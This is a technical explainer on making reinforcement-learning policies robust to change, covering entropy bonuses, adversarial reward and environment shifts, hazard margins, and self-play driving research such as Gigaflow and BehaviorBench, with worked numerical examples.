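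Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes once per trip. One route earns a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.9, and the temperature is 0.1. Always taking the better route scores 1.0. Choosing by coin toss earns 0.95 in reward and 0.07 in bonus, or 1.02 in total. The best policy takes the better route on 73% of trips, which earns 0.97 in reward and 0.06 in bonus, or 1.03 in total.

In general, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the reward that follows from the action, including later bonuses. Here the robot takes the better route about 2.7 times as often as the other, because exp(0.1/0.1) ≈ 2.7.

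Now suppose roadworks close the better route, so the robot earns nothing when it tries that route. The random policy still takes the other route on 27% of trips and earns 0.24 on average, while a policy that always takes the better route earns nothing.

| Temperature | Trips on the better route | Average reward in training | Average reward with the better route closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
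| 0.02 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.95 | 0.41 |

This protection depends on a second route that is nearly as good. If the other route earned 0.5 instead of 0.9, the robot would take it on fewer than 1% of trips at a temperature of 0.1, and its average reward after the closure would be about 0.003. Even in the original example, the robot fails on 73% of trips after the closure. The bonus is therefore most useful when a failed attempt does little harm and the robot can try again.

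Rescaling the reward also changes how random the policy is, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by ten.

### An opponent that changes the reward

To prove guarantees, theorists imagine an opponent that sees the policy and then changes the rewards to hurt it, within a limit. For the two routes, one such limit is

average over the routes of exp((r − r′)/α) ≤ 1

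where r is a route's original reward and r′ its changed reward. If the opponent lowers the reward for one route, it has to raise the other. It can never lower either by more than α × ln 2, or about 0.07.

The opponent can push the average reward down almost to 0.931 if the policy always takes the better route, but no lower than 0.950 if the policy chooses by coin toss. If the policy takes the better route 73% of the time, the opponent does the most harm by making both routes give a reward of 0.962. No other policy guarantees an average reward that high.

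Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version of this result. The best policy under a reward with an entropy bonus is also a best policy, without the bonus, under the worst reward the opponent can choose, given a penalty for departing from the original reward. In the example, that worst reward is the same for both routes, so no policy can do better than the 73% one. For SAC's bonus, the penalty grows exponentially as the opponent lowers a reward, and it grows faster at low temperatures.

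Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, concluded that such a policy isn't robust with respect to the reward used in training. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, reached the opposite conclusion because they count the bonus differently. In the example, reward and bonus add up to 1.03, but no policy can earn more than 1.0 from the original rewards, so 1.03 can't be a guarantee that covers the original rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues measure randomness relative to a reference policy, here the coin toss. This subtracts α × ln 2 from the total, which gives the guarantee of 0.962 and doesn't change which policy is best.

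Closing the route lowers its reward by 1.0, far more than the 0.07 this limit allows. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives the opponent an extra budget, which lowers the guarantee by the same amount. Covering the closure requires a budget of about 0.93, which leaves a guarantee of 0.03. The robot actually earns 0.24, so the guarantee is true but not very informative for a change this large.

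Another way to prepare for an uncertain reward is to train the policy against an actual opponent that searches a set of plausible rewards. Many rewards in such a set may differ only by potential-based shaping, so they rank all policies the same way. Suppose two actions lead to the same next state and give rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. Changing these to 0.6 and 0.2 doesn't change which action is better. When estimates are noisy, the opponent can make many useless updates that only move between such rewards.

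In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) replace each family of equivalent rewards with a single representative. They prove that this leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged if the shaping potential is zero at the start. Otherwise, shaping would add a constant to every return, and a worst-case choice can depend on such constants, as it did for the robot that faced lava.

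Their practical method first learns a representative of the original reward, then trains with an ordinary entropy bonus or a similar term. It achieved higher returns than other robust methods in all their test environments, needed fewer training steps, and its performance dropped less when the rewards changed. These tests changed only the rewards, so they don't show whether the method helps on a wetter road or with a weaker motor.

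### An opponent that changes the environment

For environment shift, the opponent has to change the transition rule instead of the reward. Eysenbach and Levine proved a guarantee for this case as well, but it requires training with a different, more pessimistic reward:

r̄ = (1/T) × ln r + H(next state)

Here T is the number of steps in an episode, and r must always be positive. The last term is the entropy of the next state, given the current state and action. If S is the policy's score in the training environment with this reward and the entropy bonus, then

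worst score under changed transitions ≥ T × exp(S)

The worst score still uses the original reward. The logarithm makes the training reward pessimistic. Without the entropy terms, the right-hand side for a single run would be T times the geometric mean of the rewards, which one bad step can reduce a lot. If ten steps each earn a reward of 1, the ordinary return and the right-hand side are both 10. If one of those rewards drops to 0.001, the ordinary return is still about 9, but the right-hand side falls to about 5.

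The set of changed environments has a budget too. A change uses more of the budget when it makes outcomes that were likely in training less likely. The opponent can use the budget on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. When the actions are discrete, the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a higher temperature protects against a larger set of changes. Many SAC programs adjust the temperature automatically to keep the entropy at a chosen level, and that level also determines the set's minimum size.

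This set leaves out some important changes. If a new wall makes a once-possible movement impossible, the change exceeds any finite budget. The proof also assumes that the next state has finite entropy, which rules out a simulator with continuous states and no randomness. Eysenbach and Levine note that their set differs from the ones control engineers normally use, and that the policy may not be robust over those. Computing the pessimistic reward also requires knowledge of the environment's randomness, unless that randomness is the same everywhere. An engineer who only switches on the bonus in SAC gets a guarantee about a different reward from the one in the program.

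Ashlag and colleagues proved that no entropy bonus can capture the effect of changed transitions exactly. Suppose every state has the same reward. Changing the transitions then has no effect on the return, so an exact correction would have to be zero. But an entropy bonus depends only on the policy and the original transitions, not on the reward, so it would have to be zero for every other reward too, even when changing the transitions does affect the return.

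An exact correction therefore has to depend on what is at stake. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, derived one. They showed that a term that depends only on the policy covers uncertain rewards, while uncertain transitions need a second term that includes the value function v, which gives the expected future return from each state. At each state, training subtracts

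‖π‖ × (a + b × γ × ‖v‖)

where a is the size of the possible changes in reward and b the size of the possible changes in transitions. The length ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. It is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action, 0.78 for the one that splits its trips 73 to 27, and 0.71 for a coin toss. ‖v‖ is calculated in the same way from the values of all the states. Always taking the same action therefore loses more points when the values are large, because landing in the wrong state can then lose more reward.

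For long tasks, the theory covers only small changes. When length is measured this way, a discount factor of 0.99 and 10,000 states limit b to at most about 0.0001. The formula is also too conservative, because it lets the opponent use "probabilities" that don't add up to 1. Later work removed this flaw but needs more computation.

The main practical advantage is speed. Derman and colleagues trained three versions of a standard algorithm on simple simulated machines, such as a cart that balances a pole. The ordinary version took 0.25 milliseconds per learning step on the cart, theirs took 0.83, and a conventional robust version, which solves a worst-case problem at every step, took 7.7. When they then changed the machines' physical properties, their version was about as robust as the conventional robust one, and both generally did better than the ordinary one, though not when the pole's mass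 changed. They didn't include an entropy bonus in the comparison, so it is unclear how much the value term adds in practice.

### Adding an obstacle after training

Eysenbach and Levine tested the bonus on a simulated robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. They trained one policy with SAC and another with TD3, a similar algorithm without an entropy bonus, then put an obstacle in the way. The SAC policy had learned to push the puck along many routes and often avoided the obstacle. The TD3 policy always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle.

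SAC and TD3 differ in more than the bonus, but another experiment varied only the temperature. In it, the researchers moved the puck after 20 steps instead of adding an obstacle. All the policies did well when the puck wasn't moved, but only the one with the highest temperature still did well after large displacements. A low temperature, like 0.02 in the route example, may give almost no protection.

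They also looked for the most harmful change to a task in which the arm inserts a peg into a hole. Both policies succeeded almost every time after small shifts of the hole. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the worst direction, only the SAC policy still succeeded, and neither succeeded after larger shifts. In tests with changed masses, SAC with a high temperature did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness.

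Adding the same amount of noise to every action of an ordinary policy works less well than rewarding randomness. In a navigation task, an agent had to pass penalized regions early on and then cross open space. The SAC policy acted almost deterministically near the penalized regions and more randomly afterwards, and it often avoided an L-shaped obstacle that appeared only in the test. With added noise, the ordinary policy could also get past the obstacle, but it strayed into the penalized regions as well.

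### Visiting more places

Random actions don't always lead to different routes. Suppose two routes have equal rewards, but on each of the ten steps of the first route, two actions have the same effect. By choosing between them at random, the policy earns a bonus of 10α ln 2 on that route. It then takes the first route 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as often as the second, so it has high entropy but hardly ever uses the second route.

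Ashlag and colleagues studied a bonus for the entropy of the states the policy visits:

H = −Σ d(s) × ln d(s)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the policy spends in state s. Choosing between two actions with the same effect doesn't increase this entropy. If each route has ten squares, using only one gives an entropy of at most ln 10, or 2.3, while using both equally gives ln 20, or 3.0.

This bonus also protects against an opponent that changes the reward, but the opponent now responds to where the policy spends its time overall. The temperature controls how much the opponent can concentrate its changes in a few states. Suppose there are 100 states and the budget is 0.1. At temperatures near zero, the opponent can lower the reward of each state by at most 0.1. At very high temperatures, the limit applies only to the average change across states, so the opponent can take 10 points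 from one state if it leaves the others alone. The second case is closer to a road closure, where all the damage is in one place.

Ashlag and colleagues trained 25 agents with each method on an empty grid and tested them under three kinds of change. They used the strongest bonus that reduced normal performance by less than 5%. The agents with the state bonus also had some action entropy, which made training more stable.

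- When a large wall blocked part of the grid, the state bonus did clearly better than action entropy alone or no bonus.
- When small obstacles were scattered over the grid, both bonuses helped, and action entropy alone did slightly better.
- When the goal moved to a random place, action entropy helped and the state bonus helped more.

The state bonus also did better when a wall blocked the usual path in a puck-pushing task. Policies with action entropy alone often failed there, although Eysenbach and Levine's SAC policy often avoided an obstacle in a similar test. The two studies used different learning algorithms and ways of choosing the temperature, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they show that an entropy bonus on actions doesn't reliably produce several routes.

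The state bonus is harder to use because the program has to estimate how widely the policy moves from a limited number of runs. With D measurements per state, halving the error of the usual estimate takes about 2ᴰ times as many runs, or about 64 times as many if D is 6. Halving the error for the average return takes four times as many.

Estimating the entropy from too few runs can even reverse the effect. If the program uses one run at a time, the policy scores best by following a single long, winding path through as many states as possible, and it has no alternative if something blocks that path. In the puck task, the state bonus had no clear advantage over action entropy when the program used only four runs per estimate. Performance in the training environment hardly changed, so tests there wouldn't have revealed the problem.

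Both kinds of entropy can also make the worst outcomes worse. Suppose one route always gives a reward of 1.0, while the other gives 2.8 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 0.9. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot takes the risky route on 27% of trips and gets −1 on about 13%. Its worst 10% of trips therefore average −1, compared with 1.0 for a robot without the bonus. If the risky route gave 1,001.8 or −1,000, its average would still be 0.9 and the robot would choose it just as often, but the worst 10% of trips would average −1,000. Ashlag and colleagues proved that this loss has no upper limit at any temperature.

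### Keeping away from an edge

An entropy bonus can also create a safety margin. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a grid world with a cliff. In the open, an agent can choose among four directions, so its entropy can be as high as ln 4, or 1.39. Next to the cliff, one direction leads over the edge, and if the agent must never take it, its entropy can be at most ln 3, or 1.10. The agent can therefore earn only a smaller bonus along the edge, and at higher temperatures its most likely path runs further from the cliff.

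Rewarding randomness works even on the platform without slips, where a fall penalty alone did not change the best policy. With an entropy bonus, the policy itself sometimes picks a bad action, so walking near the edge risks a fall or restricts its choices.

The simulator usually lets the robot step off the edge, so the designer needs to penalize falling, and the penalty has to grow with the temperature. Suppose stepping off is worth 100 points less than the best action. At a temperature of 10, the policy steps off 0.005% as often as it takes the best action. At 20 this rises to 0.7%, and at 50 to 14%. If a robot had a 0.7% chance of stepping off at each of the platform's 8 edge steps, it would fall on about 5% of trips, even on a dry floor.

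Randomness can therefore be dangerous near a hazard. Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty can make the probability of each fatal action as small as the designer likes, but no finite penalty makes it zero. Above a certain penalty, however, the policy's most likely action is safe wherever failure is still avoidable, so they suggest using the most likely action in each state after training.

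They trained such policies on two simulated machines and added random disturbances to the commands only during testing. The first machine was a pendulum that started upright. The policy received more reward the closer the pendulum leaned to 40 degrees, an angle the motor was too weak to hold, and failed if the pendulum tilted beyond 90 degrees. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood much stronger disturbances.

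The other machine was a one-legged hopping robot. Higher temperatures again made it more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and some policies stood still to collect the reward for staying upright. The penalties stayed the same on each machine, so these results are fairly direct evidence that the entropy bonus created the margin. But the tests covered only noisy commands, and a policy that keeps its distance from a known edge may still run into an obstacle that wasn't there in training.

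### When the deployed policy stops being random

Engineers often remove the randomness before they use a policy, because random choices can be undesirable in practice, such as when a car chooses its lane. In the route example, the policy's most likely action is always to take the better route. A robot that always takes that action earns 1.0 in normal conditions and nothing after the closure, the same as a robot trained without the bonus. Its guarantee against changed rewards also drops from 0.962 to 0.931.

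Making the policy deterministic preserves the margin, because the entropy bonus has already moved the most likely path away from the edge. A designer who deploys such a policy can therefore expect some protection against disturbances near known hazards, but little against a blocked route. When robustness matters, Massiani and colleagues also advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature towards the end of training, since this can remove the margin too.

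Another option is to store the alternatives as separate policies. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, train a single network that behaves differently depending on a number z, which stays fixed for a whole episode. A second network tries to guess z from the states the policy visits. The training reward is

r + c × [ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)]

where c is a weight, q(z|s) is the probability that the second network gives to the correct z, and p(z) is the chance of drawing it. With five equally likely values of z, the term in brackets is ln 5, or 1.6, if the guess is certain and correct, and 0 if the second network can only guess at random. A policy receives this bonus only if its return in the task is close enough to the best known return. Otherwise, it could earn the bonus by doing something unusual and useless.

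In a new environment, the robot tries each policy for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. If each route has its own policy, a robot facing the closure fails once, then earns 0.9 on every later trip, compared with 0.24 from choosing at random every time. The policies don't change, but the robot needs a few trials and a way to measure its return, and a crash during a trial could be unacceptable. Selecting by return also repeats any flaw in the reward, which is how Zeng and Dixit's program discarded the most reliable walking policy on grass.

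Kumar and colleagues worked out which changes the method can handle in theory. The best policy for the new environment must do nearly as well as possible in the training environment and follow the same paths in both. An obstacle with a short detour meets these conditions, but a failed motor usually doesn't, because the same commands then produce different movements. The researchers also tested the method with failed motors and with forces on a robot's joints, and report that it did better than earlier standard and robust methods.

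### Limiting how much the policy depends on the state

A related bonus encourages simple policies instead of random ones. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, subtract this amount from the reward at each step:

β × [ln π(a|s) − ln p(a)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of the chosen action in the current state, and p(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall. If the agent turns left on 25% of all steps but always turns left at a certain junction, the penalty there is β × ln 4. If it turns left everywhere, there is no penalty. An entropy bonus, by contrast, gives no reward to a policy that always takes the same action.

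Wu and Sims trained agents on a series of 20 small grid worlds, with new hazards every 100 episodes. With a larger β, performance dropped less after each change, but the agents also ended up with lower returns in every environment. The drop was smaller partly because performance was already lower before the change. With a very large β, agents sometimes did better just after a change than just before it, because they were still learning basic skills. The agents kept learning throughout, so this experiment measures how smoothly they adapted, not how robust a fixed policy was.

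A penalty on complexity could also favour the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent that ran right and ignored the coin had learned a simpler rule than the one its designers wanted, and the penalty would have made it even more likely to learn that rule.

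## Training with varied rewards and varied traffic

An entropy bonus varies the actions of one policy, but much of what changes on a road after training is the behaviour of other drivers. During self-play training, the other drivers are copies of the policy. If every copy has the same reward, the policy is trained around only one style of driving and can come to depend on it.

### Traffic made of copies

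Suppose two cars approach a gap that is wide enough for only one. A car that drives straight through earns 1 point if the other gives way and loses 3 points if it doesn't, because they crash. A car that slows down first to see what the other does earns 0.9 points. If a share q of other drivers fail to give way, driving straight through earns an average of

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 3 = 1 − 4q

This beats 0.9 as long as q is below 2.5%.

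In self-play, the copies can settle on a convention, such as the car on the left going first. Every copy follows it, so q falls to zero and slowing down loses 0.1 points with no benefit. The policy learns to drive straight through whenever it is on the left. If 10% of human drivers ignore the convention, the same policy averages 0.6 points and crashes at one gap in ten. A higher crash penalty wouldn't have prevented this, because the copies never crash into each other in training.

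The reward also shapes the driving style that all the copies share. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, point out that many driving simulators reward a car only for reaching its goal and then remove it from the scene. Cars therefore accelerate unnaturally to arrive sooner, and traffic thins out as they are removed. A policy trained this way adapts to hurried drivers and thinning traffic.

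### Two fixed rewards, one weakness

Distelzweig and colleagues built the BehaviorBench benchmark to measure this dependence. They trained policies by self-play with PPO in PufferDrive, a very fast simulator, and compared two fixed rewards.

| Term | Weight in simple reward | Weight in detailed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty for a collision (plus 0.1 per m/s of speed) | 0.5 | 3 |
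| Penalty for leaving the road | 0.5 | 3 |
| Penalty for harsh acceleration or jerk | 0 | 0.05 |
| Following the lane's direction | 0 | 0.025 |
| Extra weight on speed when driving against the lane | 0 | 1 |
| Staying near the lane's centre | 0 | 0.0038 |
| Moving forward | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Penalty for reversing | 0 | 0.005 |
| Penalty for each time step in motion | 0 | 0.000025 |

Training lasted 10¹¹ steps, counting each car's steps separately. At a tenth of a second per step, that is more than 300 years of driving. The researchers saved copies of the policies during training and tested them on 1,000 crowded scenes from the Waymo dataset. They counted at-fault collisions, meaning those the tested car caused, for instance by driving into a vehicle ahead.

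With the simple reward, the policy caused almost no collisions among cars driven by a self-play policy. Its collision rate was about ten times higher among rule-based cars, which used the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the lane and keeping a gap to the vehicle in front. This rate did not improve steadily during training, which suggests that the policy did not merely lack experience. The detailed reward produced the same pattern, with a larger difference between the two kinds of traffic.

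The detailed reward has collision and off-road penalties six times as large, as well as seven extra weights, so the comparison can't show that the added detail makes policies less robust to new traffic. The heavier penalties may have made all the copies so careful that each could rely on the others to avoid it, or the lane terms may have made the copies easier to predict. Testing these explanations would require changing one group of weights at a time.

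The next table shows results for the simple reward in four kinds of traffic. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. The scores are averages over three training runs. The other figures for the self-play driver come from a single policy that scored slightly higher. The last column is for a driver that itself follows the Intelligent Driver Model.

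| Surrounding traffic | Self-play score | Goals reached | At-fault collisions | Rule-based driver's at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59 | 96.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Model trained to imitate humans | 47 | 81.5% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Rule-based cars | 45 | 80.2% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Replayed human journeys | 37 | 63.7% | 21.2% | 3.6% |

The collision rates are better evidence of overfitting than the scores, which fell by similar proportions for both drivers when replayed journeys replaced self-play traffic. Under that change, the self-play driver's collision rate rose about 40-fold, from 0.5% to 21.2%, while the rule-based driver's rose only about 2.4-fold. However, the rule-based driver reached its goal in at most 21% of scenes, so it had fewer chances to hit anyone. The imitation model, a more active driver, also had trouble with rule-based cars, causing collisions in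 14.3% of scenes compared with 3.5% in self-play traffic. Some of the self-play driver's extra collisions may therefore come from harder traffic. But the imitation model's collision rate in replayed traffic was only 8.7%, so difficulty alone can't explain the self-play driver's increase.

Policies can also overfit to human traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained some policies only among replayed human journeys. These policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed humans, but in 0.8–1.2% when copies of the same policy drove all the cars.

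The size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained ordinary self-play policies in PufferDrive, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. These policies caused collisions with replayed humans in 2.1% of randomly chosen Waymo scenes. The corresponding figure in BehaviorBench's own random scenes was 9.5%. The two projects differed in their penalties, their treatment of pedestrians in training and their rules for assigning fault, and neither tested which of these differences matters.

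### Giving each car its own reward

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, kept self-play but gave the cars different rewards. At the start of each episode, their simulator, Gigaflow, randomly draws separate reward weights for each car from fixed ranges and keeps them fixed until the episode ends. The policy receives these weights as input along with its observations of the road, a method called reward conditioning.

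| Reward setting | Range in training | Setting for safe driving |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty (plus 0.1 per m/s of speed) | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for crossing the stop line on red | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Penalty for harsh acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Weight on following the lane's direction | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| How close the car must get to its goal | 2 to 12 metres | 10 metres |

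Drawing the weights at random produces varied traffic only if the policy can see them. Suppose running a red light saves a car time worth 0.3 points, and the penalty is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the policy sees each car's penalty, the 30% of cars with penalties below 0.3 run the light. Otherwise it can only use the average penalty, 0.5, so every car stops. For any reward term that is multiplied by its weight, hidden random weights lead to the same best policy as fixed average weights, so the copies all behave alike again.

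Each car sees its own weights but not other cars' weights or goals. It therefore can't tell whether an approaching car will obey red lights, and it has to prepare for both. In the narrow-gap example, q is no longer zero, so slowing down to check can become the better choice.

An engineer can select a driving style by fixing the reward weights, without retraining the policy. The safe settings in the table apply the highest penalties used in training for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. During training, the policy drove in this careful style among reckless cars, a combination that self-play with one fixed reward can't produce.

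### Varied cars, roads and traffic lights

Gigaflow also uses a lot of domain randomisation. The cars' response to the throttle and steering varies between 0.8 and 1.25 times normal, and the simulator adds noise to their movements. The same policy controls everything from pedestrians to trucks, with lengths from 0.8 to 7 metres. Up to 5% of the road users sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The policy learns to cope with these faulty drivers, though it isn't trained on their experience.

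The researchers also randomised the traffic lights, but kept red phases to ten seconds or less because of the discount factor, which is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds. For a car that would earn 1 point at its goal, waiting ten seconds lowers the present value of that point by about 0.03, while waiting two minutes lowers it by about 0.33. A car with a red-light penalty of 0.2 would therefore wait at the short light and run the long one. With only short lights in training, cars with high penalties never learn to run them. The researchers report that the policy also waits at much longer lights in the benchmarks, because it reacts only to the current situation. Making the training lights longer for realism could therefore make the policy worse.

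Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained the policy on 128 altered versions of eight maps from the CARLA simulator, with up to 150 road users at a time. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took just under ten days on eight graphics processors. They then tested the policy on three benchmarks it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
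| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo data | 99.2 | 94.3 |

A single policy beat all the earlier systems, which is impressive because each of those was trained or designed by hand for one benchmark. The researchers devised the overall Waymax score themselves, but their policy also had a lower underlying collision rate, at 0.43% compared with 4.59% for the best earlier system.

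In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars started from recorded positions, but versions of the Intelligent Driver Model then controlled their speed. The results therefore show robustness to rule-based cars, which the policy had never encountered in training, and to real road layouts. They provide less evidence about human drivers, although the paper describes these tests as driving among recorded human drivers. The nuPlan result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Distelzweig and colleagues found that a simple planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions clearly beats learned planners such as CaRL on the same scenes.

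The policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents when it drove among copies of itself. The researchers gave every car the safe settings, removed the noise from the cars' movements and let the policy make decisions about 15 times a second instead of three. They also made vehicles appear 10 centimetres larger on each side, which adds a safety margin without retraining. The test measures how reliably careful copies drive together, and BehaviorBench's fixed-reward policies also did very well in their own traffic.

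### How much the varied rewards contributed

Gigaflow differs from ordinary self-play in its rewards, physics, maps, faulty drivers, traffic lights and amount of training, so its benchmark results can't show which of these made the policy robust.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran an ablation, retraining their system with features removed to measure what they contribute, using about 30% of the full run's computing time. In separate runs, they removed the random reward weights, the policy's access to those weights, the noise in the cars' movements, the random physical parameters, and the last two together. They then added up how far each policy fell short of a perfect score on the three benchmarks. This is the right kind of test, because the learning algorithm stays the same and the test traffic is unfamiliar. But the results appear only in a bar chart, and the text doesn't discuss how much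 each feature contributed. The ablation also didn't test the effects of the maps, the faulty drivers or the scale of training.

BehaviorBench trained its fixed-reward policies for a tenth as many steps as Gigaflow used, and their collision rate in rule-based traffic did not decline steadily. More training of the same kind therefore seems unlikely to have closed the gap, though training ten times longer on more varied roads might have.

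Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a policy with reward conditioning for the same 10¹¹ steps. With its weights set for normal driving, it caused collisions in 3.7% of the crowded scenes with rule-based traffic, close to the 4.0% for the simple fixed reward. The comparison isn't exact, because the conditioned policy controlled the car by changing its acceleration instead of setting it directly. Still, the result suggests that reward conditioning doesn't guarantee Gigaflow's robustness. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports similar evidence from an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results, in which conditioning produced the intended range of driving styles but the policies didn't reach Gigaflow's performance.

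### Handing difficult moments to the learned policy

Another remedy is to keep the simple reward and combine the self-play policy with a rule-based planner, as Distelzweig and colleagues did with a planner called PDM. Neither the policy nor PDM was consistently better on its own. Among rule-based cars, the self-play policy scored 45 to PDM's 24 in crowded scenes, but 58 to PDM's 64 in randomly chosen ones.

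At each step, PDM assumes that the vehicles around it will keep their current velocity for four seconds. It considers 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds, scores each for safety, progress and comfort, and carries out the best. PDM can't change lanes, so it often gets stuck. If all 15 options score zero, the hybrid planner simulates the learned policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks the one with the best result.

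In the crowded scenes, the hybrid scored 57 among rule-based cars and 52 among replayed humans, compared with 45 and 37 for the self-play policy alone. At-fault collisions fell from 4.0% to 0.8% with rule-based cars and from 21.2% to 11.5% with replayed humans. The drop in collisions matters more than the gain in score, part of which arises because the hybrid chooses among the policy's actions with the same formula that the benchmark uses for grading. The hybrid is still far from safe, since it caused a collision in more than one in ten scenes with replayed humans. Among very cautious cars, it did no better than the self-play policy alone.

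The hybrid also relies on the assumption that other vehicles won't react. Simulating the policy's actions for longer than one second gradually lowered the score in crowded scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues think this is because the planner becomes too cautious under the assumption that other cars will never make room.

### Anchoring the policy to human driving

A designer who knows that the car will meet people can use recordings of people. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play while penalising it for departing from the anchor:

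loss = PPO's usual loss + λ × Σ τ(a) × ln[τ(a)/π(a)]

Here τ(a) is the probability that the anchor takes action a in the current situation, π(a) is the policy's probability, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the anchor brakes at a junction 80% of the time and otherwise drives on. The sum is zero if the policy also brakes 80% of the time, and about 1.36 if it brakes only 10% of the time.

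This helps because the task reward often doesn't depend on which convention the cars adopt. In the gap example, "left goes first" and "right goes first" earn the same reward in self-play, so the cars learn one or the other by chance. A small penalty is enough to make them favour the convention people use.

The reward was the same with and without the anchor, so the experiment isolates the anchor's effect well. In tests with replayed human drivers, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% of scenes without the anchor to 0.7% with it. More human data hardly helped: the rate was 0.6% with three hours and 0.8% with 30 hours. Collisions also became less severe. Without human data, about 50 of 213 collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with about one of 62 for an anchored policy.

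Some of the benefit probably comes from driving more slowly. Anchored cars took 64 steps on average to finish an episode, while the others took 38. Anchored cars also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%, which offsets more than half of the reduction in at-fault collisions. In the 200 hardest scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

The training recordings and the test drivers both came from the Waymo dataset, so the results show that the policy fits in better with drivers like those in the recordings. A policy anchored to recordings from one country might even learn the wrong driving convention for another.

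Chang and colleagues put the human data into the reward by adding a term proportional to the logarithm of the probability that a large model of human driving gives to the car's action. An action with a probability of 50% receives −0.7 before weighting, and one with a probability of 1% receives −4.6. They also added a penalty for departing from the model, much like the one above. Their policy scored 0.741 on a scale of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model in their comparison.

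However, a policy that drives more like people can also crash more often. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving scored highest for realism, at 0.755 compared with 0.725 for the policy anchored to 30 minutes of data, but it caused more than twice as many collisions with replayed humans.

### Generated worlds and mixed road users

Other recent projects add variety outside the reward weights. *TerraZero* (2026) trains by self-play, without human demonstrations, in driving worlds generated by a program. It criticises Gigaflow for using only synthetic maps and for making all road users move in the same way. *SHRED* (2026) similarly objects that a pedestrian in Gigaflow is a very small vehicle that accelerates and steers like a car, whereas a real pedestrian can stop instantly or step sideways. *SHRED* trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together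 and gives each type its own way of moving, reward and kind of goal.

These differences matter for robustness because random reward weights can only change what a simulated road user is rewarded for. If its body can't step sideways off a kerb, no choice of weights will prepare the other cars for that movement. But changing bodies, rewards and goals together makes it even harder to tell which of them helps.

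*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* extends self-play to policies that drive from camera-like images. It trains them with DAgger, in which the policy drives and a teacher supplies the action the policy should have taken. The reward therefore does not train the driving policy directly, so any variety in the traffic has to come from elsewhere.

### Choosing the ranges

With reward conditioning, the designer still has to choose weights. As Distelzweig and colleagues point out, this now means choosing a whole distribution of them, and the training run is very large.

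The range of penalties used in training can change how the policy drives. Suppose that only cars with a collision penalty below 0.1 refuse to give way. If penalties are spread evenly between 0 and 3, about 3.3% of cars refuse, just above the 2.5% at which slowing down becomes worthwhile. If the designer raises the lower limit to 0.5 to get tidier traffic, every car gives way, and the policy goes back to driving straight through. A range with too many reckless cars could instead produce a policy that hesitates at every junction.

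Ranges that work in one simulator may not suit another. Distelzweig and colleagues based their reward on Gigaflow's but cut the upper limit for the comfort penalty to a third and raised the one for lane-centring more than sixfold. They also added random speed limits and a penalty for getting too close in time to the vehicle ahead.

The designer then has to pick one setting for use, and the weights don't always have the effects their names suggest. Distelzweig and colleagues changed one setting at a time in their normal driving style. Cutting the collision penalty from 3 to 0.3 raised at-fault collisions from 3.7% to 4.9%, as expected. Halving the speed limit slowed the car by 2.2 m/s but also raised uncomfortable movements from 0.6 to 4.8 per episode, probably because the car kept braking to stay under the limit. Reducing the weight on following the lane's direction about 50-fold had no clear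 effect.

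## Testing a reward under change and finding what failed

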